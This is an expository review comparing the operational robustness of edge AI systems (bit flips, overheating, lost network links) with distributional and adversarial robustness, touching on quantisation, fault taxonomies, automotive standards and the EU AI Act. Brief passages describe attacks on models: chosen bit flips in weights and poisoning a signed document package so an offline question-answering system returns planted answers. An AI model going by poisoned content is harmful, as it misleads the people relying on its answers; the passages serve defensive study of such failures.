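# Robustness of edge AI to hardware failures and communication outages, compared with adversarial and distributional robustness

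## Edge deployment and the ways its parts fail

Edge deployment means running an AI model on or near the device that uses its output, instead of in a distant data centre. The device may be a phone, a robot, a car or a small server in the same building. Engineers put models there for speed and privacy, and because some places lack a reliable connection. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions rural areas, underground trains and disaster zones.

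Edge models used to be small and specialised for one job, such as detecting objects in a camera image. Many are now foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Language models are the most familiar kind; another is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Outside the data centre, a foundation model lacks the spare machines, cooling and wired network that would help keep it running. It can then fail on an ordinary input, without any attack, because a memory chip corrupts a number, a battery runs flat or a radio link drops. Operational robustness is the ability of a deployed system to keep giving acceptable service when its hardware or communication links fail.

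In *Offline AI Modules*, Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami (2026) designed a voice assistant for African language communities with poor or no internet access. It runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a credit card, and their standard tests run with the network disconnected. A speech recogniser passes text to a language model, which passes its reply to a speech synthesiser, all on the same board. The fastest language model they tried, Google's Gemma 4 E2B, used about 2.3 GB of memory and produced 7.5 tokens (word fragments) a second after a wait of about two seconds. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026) presents a similar offline assistant on a board with 8 GB of memory.

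A household robot can do more damage. A San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can clean people's homes as a service, as Frandino (2026) reported in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* The usual design, which Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *HomeBody*, has a reasoning model that interprets the request, a VLA that produces commands and a controller that carries out the motion. (Their own humanoid, which tidied an unfamiliar kitchen under the guidance of GPT Astra, does without the VLA.)

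A driverless taxi has the least time to respond, because its perception and planning loops run in milliseconds. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, treats self-driving vehicles as a leading case of edge machine learning. A mobile network connects the taxi to its operator.

### Making a large model fit: INT8 quantisation

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 GB. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) note in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* that OpenVLA-7B, an open VLA with 7 billion weights, needs about 14 GB. On a 16 GB Jetson Orin NX, one of Nvidia's small computers for robots, that leaves little memory for the operating system and camera buffers.

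INT8 quantisation represents each weight as an 8-bit integer multiplied by a shared scale. In a common version, the software divides the largest absolute value in a block of weights by 127 to get the scale *s*. It then stores each weight *w* as *q*, the whole number nearest to *w*/*s*. When the model runs, the chip uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. With a scale of 0.002, a weight of 0.0503 becomes the integer 25, and the chip uses 0.05. The rounding error is at most half of *s*.

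Afariogun and colleagues report that this shrinks a 3-billion-weight model from 6.0 GB to 3.3 GB. The saving is a little less than half because the scales also take up memory. In their tests on a Jetson Orin NX, Gemma 4 E2B sorted 400 news articles by topic with 89.0% accuracy at 8 bits and 88.8% at 16, a difference well within chance. The 8-bit version also generated 18.6 tokens a second, compared with 11.0 at 16 bits, because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token and 8-bit weights are smaller. Many edge systems now use fewer than 8 bits. A 4-bit version of the 3-billion-weight model takes 1.9 GB, and according to Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026), a mix of 2-bit and 4-bit weights lets Gemma 4 E2B run in under 1.5 GB on some devices.

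Quantisation also changes how much a single bit flip can alter a weight. With a scale of 0.002, a weight of 0.05 is stored as the integer 25. In the usual coding of signed 8-bit integers, flipping the lowest bit changes 25 to 24 and the weight to 0.048. Flipping the top bit, which counts for −128, changes 25 to −103 and the weight to −0.206. This is the largest change that one flip in the integer can cause. A 16-bit floating-point weight can change far more because some of its bits encode an exponent. In the common bfloat16 format, one flip can turn 0.05 into roughly 10³⁷. A flip in an INT8 scale, however, alters every weight that shares it.

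### Where the computation runs

Designers can run the whole model on the device, split it between the device and a server, or offload all of it, which means sending the computation to another machine over a network. Servers in the same building or at a mobile base station count as part of the edge, but cloud servers do not. A robot that relies on a cloud server also depends on a network connection, but over a longer route.

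| Placement | What crosses the network | What must work for an answer to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| All on the device | Nothing | Battery or mains supply, cooling, sensors, storage, memory, processor, model software, and the speaker or motors |
| Split | Partly processed data, such as image features or the model's working memory | Everything in the row above, plus the radio, the network route, the server with its power and software, and the hand-over between the two halves of the model |
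| All offloaded | Images or speech in one direction, actions or text in the other | The device's power, sensors, radio and motors or speaker, the network route, and a server with capacity free at that moment |

Even the first row involves a long sequence of steps. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a benchmark of VLAs on edge hardware, divides one call to the model into seven stages, including image preparation on the main processor, data transfer, vision encoding, prefill (the pass that reads the whole input) and action generation. If any stage stalls, the robot gets no new command.

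Edge models also have little time to compute each command. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *EcoVLA*, say a robot needs ten or more commands a second when it interacts with moving things, and report that OpenVLA takes over a second per call on a Jetson AGX Orin. Smaller models come closer to that rate. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-Edge*, ran a compact 4-bit VLA entirely offline on similar hardware at about 150 milliseconds per call, or 6.6 calls a second.

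Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* that offloading to a consumer graphics card over Wi-Fi gives faster answers than computing inside the robot on a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's larger robot computer. But their analytical model uses a fixed delay and bandwidth for each network, so it cannot represent a dropped connection. Zhou and colleagues point out that a robot that only senses and moves, leaving computation to a server, has no guarantee of a timely answer once the network fluctuates or other robots queue for the same server.

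The two groups disagree about splitting. Jiang and colleagues put the vision and language parts of a VLA on a server and the part that generates actions on the robot. The server must then send over its working memory for the request, which takes about 44 milliseconds on Wi-Fi 7 and 258 on 5G, while the Jetson Thor could finish the whole job alone in 53. They conclude that splitting is rarely worth it. Zhou and colleagues move the split as conditions change, and report up to 236% better energy efficiency than existing splitting methods while keeping to 20 actions a second. The groups disagree partly because the first is aiming for speed and the second for energy efficiency. On reliability, the table shows fairly clearly that a split model depends on the most parts, unless the robot also carries a complete model it can fall back on. On phones, Apple pairs a model of roughly 3 billion weights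 with a larger one on a server, and the requests that the small model can handle need no network.

*Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) compared running models on board with offloading them on three robots, one of them built for homes and workplaces. The full set of models for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects did not fit on an onboard computer with 32 GB. They fit on a Jetson Thor, but it drained the batteries up to 160% faster. Offloading eased both problems, but a few tens of milliseconds of extra network delay reduced the accuracy of object handling by over 10%.

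### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and most follow the taxonomy in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause of a problem. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is wrong or missing service that a user of the system could notice.

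Suppose the household robot's VLA stores the weight 0.05 as the integer 25, and a high-energy particle from space strikes the memory cell that holds the top bit. The strike is the fault, and the wrong value now stored, −103, is the error. The error may never have a visible effect, because the robot may restart and load a clean copy of its weights, or its next task may barely use this one. Otherwise the chip multiplies −103 by some input and adds the wrong product to a sum, which carries the error into the next layer of the network. A failure occurs only if the robot then acts wrongly, for example by closing its gripper two centimetres to the left of the glass and knocking it over. If no hardware or software check reports anything, engineers call this silent data corruption.

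The labels depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A memory chip's job is to return what a program stored in it, so returning −103 is already a failure of the chip. The chip's failure is a fault for the VLA, and the VLA's wrong command is a fault for the robot. Avizienis and colleagues describe this chain in general terms, with each component's failure becoming a fault in the system that contains it. Designers can break the chain at several points, from the memory chip up to the motor controller.

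Some faults have no effect at first. For example, a defect in memory that no program uses is "dormant" in the taxonomy, and it becomes active when someone installs a larger model that uses that memory.

The taxonomy also sorts faults by whether someone meant harm. Cosmic rays and worn-out components are natural faults, while a technician who enters a wrong setting causes a human-made fault without malice. Avizienis and colleagues describe a malicious hardware fault in which someone heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer, hoping the resulting errors will break its security. A cosmic ray could flip the same bit and cause the same failure, but it strikes at random, while an attacker can choose the moment and sometimes the target.

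### Kinds of fault, kinds of failure

*Robust AI* groups hardware faults by how long they last. The particle strike is a transient fault, since it does its damage once and rewriting the cell corrects it. Engineers call a temporary fault that changes bits without harming the device a soft error. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like a camera connector that loses contact whenever the robot swings its arm. A permanent fault, such as a worn-out storage card in the voice assistant, lasts until someone replaces the part. Avizienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to cover both transient hardware faults and software bugs that nobody can reliably reproduce. The textbook's narrower sense suits hardware better because it separates faults that need a repair, such as a loose connector, from transient ones that don't.

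Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues list five types of failure in *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge*: crash, omission, timing, partition and Byzantine. In a crash, everything stops, as when the voice assistant's battery runs flat. In an omission, the system keeps running but a message or result never arrives, as when the Wi-Fi loses a single camera frame on its way from the robot to a server. In a timing failure, the answer is correct but comes at the wrong moment, as when the robot's processor overheats and slows down, and the command to grip arrives after the object has rolled away. A partition cuts the system into parts that still work but can't communicate, as when the taxi enters a tunnel and loses contact with the operator's computers. In a Byzantine failure, a component gives conflicting information to different parts of the system. A broken position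 sensor in the taxi, for example, might send one location to the route planner and another to the braking computer, each plausible by itself.

Because a crash is easy to notice, some designers build components that stop when something goes wrong. Avizienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if halting is, to an acceptable extent, the only way it fails. This works well for a voice assistant but less well for a self-driving taxi in the fast lane, where stopping can be dangerous.

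### Why the edge is harder than a data centre

Large models were developed in buildings with ample power and cooling, and Grover and colleagues observe that mobile machines have neither. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi 5 draws about 6 to 9 watts while running a small vision-language model, and in the field a battery supplies that power. A small sealed case traps heat, so the processor slows down or shuts off to prevent damage. Memory is scarce even for tiny models. In *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with 1 billion weights, may still need over 500 MB with its weights stored at 4 bits each.

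Network links are also worse at the edge. Gudipaty and colleagues compared five servers on fast wired Ethernet with five Jetson Orin NX boards on Wi-Fi, which represented battlefield equipment. For the same image classifier, computing time was 400% higher on the boards and network delay was around 3,500% higher.

Edge devices also face faults caused by their surroundings. Data centres are locked, but edge devices sit in homes, in streets and, in the examples of Zhao and colleagues, on offshore platforms and in disaster zones, where they are exposed to tampering and weather. When a server in a data centre fails, a standby machine in the same building can take over, and a technician can replace the broken one later. The edge has few idle machines, as Gudipaty and colleagues stress, and its devices are scattered, so a repair may have to wait until somebody travels to the site with the right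 part. The parts list for the Raspberry Pi assistant has one main board and one add-on card that holds the microphone and speaker. If either breaks, the assistant stops working until a replacement arrives. A second board running in reserve would shorten the outage but would drain the same battery.

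## Three kinds of robustness and what separates them

A broken board stops the Raspberry Pi assistant, but machine-learning researchers usually use "robustness" to mean how well a model copes with data unlike its training data, or with inputs that an opponent designed to fool it. A common notation shows where these two problems differ from a hardware failure.

### Definitions

Let *U*(*x*, *θ*, *h*, *c*) be the quality of a system's service at a given moment. The input *x* might be a camera image with a spoken instruction, and *θ* is the model's weights as the developer released them. The hardware state *h* includes conditions such as flipped bits, an overheated processor or a flat battery. The link state *c* describes whether the connection is up, how much delay it adds and how many messages it loses. The symbols *h*₀ and *c*₀ denote hardware and a link that are working properly.

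*U* scores the whole service, not only the model's output, so a correct command that reaches the gripper too late scores badly. A bit flip in a stored weight counts as a change in *h*, even though the chip then computes with a wrong weight, because the developer's *θ* is still intact elsewhere. Reloading *θ* fixes the bit flip but would not fix a badly trained model.

Distributional robustness concerns a change in where the inputs come from. If *P* is the distribution of the training data and *Q* the distribution in use, define

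*D*(*Q*) = average of *U*(*x*, *θ*, *h*₀, *c*₀) over inputs *x* drawn from *Q*.

The model is robust to the shift if *D*(*Q*) stays close to *D*(*P*). In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) describe this comparison as common practice. Researchers measure accuracy on the original test data and on shifted data, and a smaller gap means better robustness. In one of their examples, a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, which changes how the images look. They also warn that a model can appear more robust under one accuracy metric than another.

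Adversarial robustness replaces an average with a worst case. Suppose an opponent can turn *x* into any *x*′ in a set *S*(*x*). Then

*A* = average, over *x* drawn from *P*, of the lowest *U*(*x*′, *θ*, *h*₀, *c*₀) for any *x*′ in *S*(*x*).

The set *S*(*x*) often consists of inputs close to the original, such as all texts within a certain number of edits or all images within a certain Euclidean distance. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, object that these inputs are not guaranteed to resemble what a hospital would encounter. An opponent who can poison the training data also has some choice over *θ*, and one with a radio jammer has some choice over *c*, so the minimum is then taken over those as well.

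For operational robustness, the inputs keep their usual distribution and *θ* stays fixed, while hardware and link change at random over time. Call their states at time *t* *h*ₜ and *c*ₜ, and let *τ* be the lowest quality that counts as acceptable. Then

*O*(*τ*) = long-run share of time in which *U*(*x*ₜ, *θ*, *h*ₜ, *c*ₜ) is at least *τ*.

This is availability, the fraction of time a system provides its service, where *τ* defines what counts as service. *O* will usually be below 1 even on perfect hardware, because models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. To isolate the operational part of this shortfall, a tester would compare *O* with its baseline value, when hardware and link stay at *h*₀ and *c*₀ throughout. An ordinary accuracy benchmark measures only that baseline.

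The link state needs a little more care, because edge systems differ in how much they rely on a connection. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, propose five regimes:

- C0: permanent broadband to the cloud, with the model there or split between cloud and device.
- C1: the model runs locally, with the cloud as a fallback.
- C2: the system runs offline and synchronises at intervals.
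- C3: updates arrive only through controlled channels, such as approved storage media.
- C4: no physical connection to outside networks.

A regime describes how *c* behaves over time and how strongly *U* depends on *c*. At C0, if the model is in the cloud, service stops as soon as the link drops. At C2, the assistant keeps answering, and a long outage mainly leaves its knowledge out of date. At C4, there is no outside link to lose, so operational robustness depends almost entirely on the hardware.

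### Random faults and chosen ones

| | Distributional | Adversarial | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The distribution of inputs | Inputs, and sometimes weights, hardware or link, within the opponent's reach | Hardware and link, over time |
| Cause | New places, users, seasons or equipment | Someone who wants the system to fail | Wear, heat, radiation, flat batteries, lost signal |
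| Measure of success | Average quality on new data compared with old | Quality in the worst case the opponent can bring about | Share of time with acceptable service |
| Who usually has to act | Model developer, and whoever collects the data | Model developer and security staff | Device maker, system integrator and network operator |
| Usual remedy | Broader training data, retraining, watching for drift | Adversarial training, input checks, access control | Error-correcting memory, spare parts, fallback models, safe states |

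The row on measurement has the largest practical consequences. In the earlier bit-flip example, flipping a random bit of the INT8 weight of 0.05 changes the weight by 0.064 on average, while an attacker who can choose the bit can change it by 0.256 every time. The gap between random and chosen flips widens with the size of the model. OpenVLA-7B with 8-bit weights has about 56 billion weight bits, so if particle strikes fall evenly, each bit receives about one strike in 56 billion. A cosmic ray is therefore very unlikely to hit a particular bit, but those odds don't apply to an attacker who knows which bit matters and has a way of flipping it.

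The remedies reflect the same difference. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) describes adversarial training as two nested loops. The inner loop searches for the most damaging change to an example within a set limit, and the outer loop adjusts the weights so that the model does better on those changed examples. The inner loop stands in for the opponent in *A*. Particle strikes and dead batteries aren't selected to do the most damage, so an engineer can do well by making the common faults harmless and the serious ones rare.

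Good results on one kind of robustness are weak evidence of another, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found when they ran a question-answering system on a Raspberry Pi 5 with the network cut off. The system looks up passages in a stored set of documents and gives them to a local language model. With a 3-billion-weight model, the system's replies contained the reference answer for 75% of the questions that had one, so losing the network did not stop the service. The researchers then planted false answers in a correctly signed package of documents and installed it. When they retested the system on 30 questions it had previously got right, it got none right and returned the planted answer for 14.

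### One robot and one glass

Suppose a household robot has to carry a wine glass from the table to the dishwasher. Its VLA runs on a server elsewhere in the house, which the robot reaches over Wi-Fi. The service scores 1 if the glass is in the rack, unbroken, within a minute; 0.5 if the robot sets the glass down safely and asks for help; and 0 if it drops the glass or freezes while holding it. The numbers that follow are invented.

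A tester measures distributional robustness by taking the robot to a kitchen unlike those in its training data, with dim lighting and stemmed glasses instead of tumblers. The robot moves 200 glasses in each kind of kitchen, and its average score falls from 0.95 in the familiar kind to 0.80 in the unfamiliar kind. The computer and the Wi-Fi work perfectly throughout. The manufacturer collects more examples with stemmed glasses, retrains the model, and can send the new version to every robot it has sold.

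To measure adversarial robustness, the tester goes back to a familiar kitchen and looks for a small sticker that makes the robot misjudge where the glass is. She tries thousands of patterns in simulation and puts the worst one on a real glass. The result depends on how the robot handles that sticker, even though nearly all the others were harmless.

For operational robustness, she keeps the lighting and glasses the same and lets the robot work for a month, during which the Wi-Fi is down 1% of the time. Ignoring the model's ordinary mistakes, *O*(1), the share of time with full service, is then 99%. If the robot freezes whenever it loses the server, *O*(0.5) is also 99%. If the manufacturer added a small onboard model that could only put the glass down, *O*(1) would stay at 99%, but *O*(0.5) would rise to nearly 100%. However, a robot that never moved and always asked for help would also have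 an *O*(0.5) of 100%. Because a single threshold can make a useless robot look good, it makes sense to report results for at least two.

Even with two thresholds, *O* doesn't show how the outage time is spread. One per cent of a day is about 14 minutes, and *O* is the same whether that comes as a single outage or as 864 gaps of one second each. A single outage after dinner is a nuisance the household can wait out. But some of the one-second gaps will come while the robot is holding a glass, and at ten commands a second, it will then miss ten in a row.

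All three tests may leave the same broken glass on the floor. An investigator can partly narrow down the cause by replaying the stored camera images through a clean copy of the model on a healthy machine, with the same random seed. If the model produces the bad command again, the cause lies in the input or the model, and the next step is to look for an adversarial sticker. If it doesn't, the hardware or the communication link is the more likely cause. This works only if the robot kept its images and recorded which commands arrived and when.

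### How textbooks and surveys sort the same failures

The textbook *Robust AI* comes closest to these definitions. It divides its subject into hardware failures, malicious manipulation and environmental change. By environmental change it mainly means data that drift over time, though it also discusses software bugs and design flaws there. Lost connections have no category of their own, but the textbook includes them among its cases. In February 2017 an engineer at Amazon Web Services entered a wrong command during maintenance and shut down many servers in one American region. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa stopped responding until the company restored the servers about four hours later. The speakers in people's homes still worked and the questions were ordinary, so this was an operational failure.

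In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white trailer that its software had failed to distinguish from a bright sky, and the driver died. The crash looks like a failure of distributional robustness, because the textbook's account mentions no broken part or attacker, only an input that the system handled badly. The textbook nevertheless uses the crash to show how faults affect machine learning on edge devices.

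Software defects don't fit neatly into any one category. The textbook quotes a 2015 US Federal Aviation Administration directive about the Boeing 787. If all four main generator control units were switched on together and stayed on for 248 days, they would shut down simultaneously and cut the aircraft's AC power. The cause was a programming error present from the first day. To the crew, it would have looked like four pieces of equipment failing at once, and redundancy would not have helped because all four units ran the same software.

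Hardware is much less prominent in surveys of models. Kumar and Mishra define robustness as how far a model's output stays stable or correct when someone perturbs the input or draws it from a distribution other than the training one. In the notation above, only *x* moves. They list seven dimensions:

- resistance to adversarial attacks
- performance on out-of-distribution data
- sensitivity to the wording of prompts
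- handling of noisy input
- consistency of outputs
- fairness under stress
- robustness on particular tasks, such as logical reasoning.

None of these is about hardware. Bit flips are discussed as a weakness of the transformer architecture, but only as an attack in which flipping a few chosen bits in a large model's weights can make it fail catastrophically. Random flips differ from this attack because nobody chooses the bits.

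The pattern is similar in medicine. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that about 31% had no robustness assessment. For a third of the models, the evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets, and only 5.9% had been tested on deliberately shifted data. None of the 17 robustness concepts the researchers list concerns the computer that runs the model or the network that connects it. Even "vendor robustness" refers to scanners from different manufacturers, which change the images and therefore *x*.

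They propose that developers write a specification for each task, listing the situations that a test must cover. They name nine for a pharmacy chatbot, including typing errors, missing patient information and requests for drugs that don't exist. The proposal would also allow developers to add a tenth, such as losing the connection to the drug database halfway through a conversation.

The most likely reason for the gap is that these surveys cover models, and a model by itself has no battery or radio. Nolte and colleagues point out that machine-learning research focuses on models, while EU law regulates whole systems, which also contain sensors, databases and network components. A company that ships a robot has reason to think about *h* and *c*, but someone who runs downloaded weights on a benchmark does not.

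Some writers on edge computing use one term for all three kinds of robustness. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) define "resilience" as the ability to keep critical functions going, with limited loss of performance, under both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. The problems they say a resilient system must withstand include crashed devices, lost communication, poisoned models and drifting data. Fault tolerance, in their account, deals with failures that the designers listed in advance and mostly relies on fixed recovery procedures. A resilient system must also detect unforeseen problems, adapt to them and learn from them.

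There is a practical case for treating failures and attacks together. When a device in a network starts sending bad data, the others should stop relying on that device, whether the cause is a worn-out chip or an intruder. Several of the remedies that Sen and Dasgupta recommend don't require knowing the cause, such as detecting anomalies, moving tasks to healthy machines and restoring an earlier saved state. Others are specific to one cause. A second communication route keeps data flowing when the first one fails, but it doesn't filter out doctored images. Adversarial training may help with doctored images, but it can't restore a lost connection. "Resilience" is a reasonable name for the overall goal, but an engineer choosing what to build still has to know which threat each measure addresses.

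### Three standards for one car

The car industry uses separate standards for different kinds of robustness. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. These include random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips, and systematic failures, such as a design error. According to the textbook, the standard grades systems by risk from level A, the lowest, to level D, the highest.

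ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, either because the intended function isn't good enough for the situation or because a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. A typical example is a camera system that cannot tell a white trailer from a bright sky. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity threats, such as an attacker sending forged messages to the brakes.

ISO 26262 corresponds roughly to operational robustness, ISO 21448 to distributional and ISO/SAE 21434 to adversarial. Lost connections don't fit this mapping neatly. If the modem in a driverless taxi burns out, that is a malfunction, and ISO 26262 applies. If the taxi enters a tunnel with no signal, the modem still works, so on the definitions above the outage looks more like a limit of the intended function, which ISO 21448 covers. The taxi loses contact with its operator in both cases and needs the same plan for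 what to do next.

AI makes the division even harder to maintain. A neural network can miss a pedestrian in a wheelchair because its training data had too few wheelchair users, or because a hardware fault corrupted a calculation, and the two failures look alike from inside the car. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification published in December 2024, covers both. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as the sources of risk in a vehicle's AI elements, but does not list attacks. Output insufficiencies are close to what ISO 21448 covers, and the other two categories come from ISO 26262.

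The specification also covers interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle that can affect its safety. That wording seems broad enough to include a model on a remote server, so the manufacturer of a taxi that depends on one would have to consider what happens when the server stops responding. ISO describes the document as a set of safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The document focuses on machine learning in general and omits details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it contains no instructions for protecting a VLA's weights. By February 2026, ISO had marked it for revision.

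### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law distinguishes kinds of robustness by whether someone causes the failure on purpose. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include certain safety components of regulated products and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or law enforcement. An offline voice assistant would normally fall outside the article, unless someone used it for a high-risk purpose such as screening job applicants.

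Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers unintentional failures. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The paragraph doesn't mention networks, but a dropped connection is fairly clearly a fault in the system or its environment. The paragraph also requires systems that keep learning after release to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. That is a distributional problem, so the paragraph covers both operational and distributional robustness.

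Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. It requires systems to be resilient when someone without authorisation exploits a weakness to change what they produce, how well they work or how people can use them. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues say has no established meaning in machine learning.

EU institutions did not always separate robustness from cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues trace the split to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. The 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act had included resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and a recital of the final Act still does. The split also fits poorly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts accidental causes as cyberthreats.

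The AI Act does not define robustness. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the legal term matches what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, meaning robustness to shifted or noisy data. This reading fits the part of paragraph 4 on feedback loops but is too narrow for the rest, because research on shifted data does not address measures such as backup batteries. They come closer to operational robustness when they discuss systems rather than models, writing that every component should contribute to robustness in case some fail.

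The required level is also uncertain. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", and paragraph 5 requires only that they be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as what "appropriate" means for robustness, subject to the state of the art and an acceptable remaining risk. On their reading, the duty about faults is stricter than the duty about attacks, perhaps because faults are mostly within the provider's control. That reasoning fits a memory chip, which the provider selects and can test, better than a mobile network, whose signal a robot's maker can't maintain. The maker can decide what the robot does without a signal, so a sensible standard would assess that behaviour.

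The Act also does not define "lifecycle" or "consistently". Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistent performance could mean low variance over time, but acknowledge that the right amount depends on context. Variance is a poor guide to operational robustness. For example, one robot might give perfect service (quality 1.0) 99% of the time and none (quality 0) for the remaining 1%, while another spends half its time at 0.8 and half at 1.0. Their variances are almost the same, at 0.0099 and 0.01. If 0.7 is good enough, the second robot never fails, while the first is out of service for about 14 minutes a day. A minimum quality threshold would distinguish the two, which is a reason for standards bodies to include one. Paragraph 2 leaves the methods of measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage.

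None of this binds providers yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026, when standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It applies Article 15 from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The wording of Article 15 is unchanged, but systems that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meet certain of its conditions will count as satisfying Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This does not extend to robustness, so a provider still has to deal with faults and redundancy separately.

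The amendment also moves machinery into a group of products that already includes motor vehicles. Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to this group. Instead, the Commission must add requirements reflecting those of the AI Act to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The legal requirements on faults and backup plans for household robots that count as machinery will therefore come from rules that the Commission adopts under that regulation.

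## What hardware faults do to a foundation model

A legal duty to withstand faults is hard to apply without knowing how often hardware corrupts a number and how much harm one corrupted number does. Researchers can study the harm through fault injection, deliberately introducing faults in a test, and several groups did this for language models in 2026. Much less is known about how often such faults occur on edge devices.

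### Where bit errors come from

Radiation is the best-known cause of these faults, as when a particle strikes a memory cell. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* that GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large models, are especially exposed to it on satellites.

On a battery-powered robot, low voltage may matter more. The power a chip uses rises with roughly the square of its supply voltage, so going from 0.9 to 0.8 volts saves about a fifth of the power. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the lower voltage can cause errors. In on-chip memory, it leaves less margin between a 0 and a 1, so electrical noise can flip a bit. In arithmetic circuits, signals take longer to arrive, so the chip may record a result before the calculation has finished.

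Chai and colleagues list temperature swings among the causes of soft errors. Temperature and age also influence the errors Meta finds in its data centres, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*.

Chips can leave the factory with a defect or develop one with use. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that had silently produced wrong results. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the faults, while 40% appeared after about a year of service. After analysis, the vendor blamed sustained heavy computation, which slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. GPUs that had started to make errors usually made more of them over time.

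Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for soft errors. These are shares of devices, so they don't show how often a faulty device produces errors. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rate, reporting 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, or about one incident for every 220 years of continuous work by a single GPU. Every fault recurred on the same device, but none appeared on every run. One faulty GPU that repeated the same matrix multiplication about 920,000 times was nearly always right, but occasionally gave one of three wrong answers.

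Silent data corruption can therefore have many causes, including a particle strike, a late signal or a worn circuit. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, call it a symptom. Error-correcting memory (ECC) prevents some of it by storing extra bits that let it repair a single flip, but it usually can't repair two flips in the same word. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) lists ten such double-bit errors among the H100 GPUs of Delta, a research supercomputer. ECC also didn't help with ByteDance's 23 GPUs, because their faults were in the arithmetic circuits rather than in memory.

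### Errors that stay and errors that pass

A flipped bit in a stored weight stays flipped until software reloads the model, so the offline voice assistant would use the wrong value for every token it generated. If nobody restarted it for months, more flips would accumulate.

An error in a single calculation leaves the model's weights intact, but it can affect the rest of the answer. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache, and each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next. A calculation error can corrupt the cache or change a generated token. Starting a new conversation clears this damage, but it would not repair a corrupted weight.

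A defective circuit is harder to classify. Each wrong result is a temporary error, but the circuit will produce more whenever it receives inputs that trigger the defect, and reloading the model doesn't help.

### One flipped bit in one weight

Suppose a model has a weight of 0.02. In 32-bit floating point, one bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction, so the chip stores 0.02 as roughly 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. The top exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸ and turns 0.02 into about 6.8 × 10³⁶. Each of the other 31 possible flips leaves the weight between −0.02 and 0.32, so a random flip has a one in 32 chance of making the weight enormous and is otherwise mild.

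Stored as INT8 with a scale of 0.001, the same weight becomes 20, and a single bit flip can raise it no higher than 84 (0.084) and lower it no further than −108 (−0.108). The average flip changes the weight by 0.032, which is more than its original value of 0.02, so INT8 flips are more often noticeable than floating-point flips.

The bfloat16 format has as many exponent bits as 32-bit floating point. Standard float16 has fewer, so its worst bit flip turns 0.02 into only about 1,300, far less than in the bfloat16 case described earlier.

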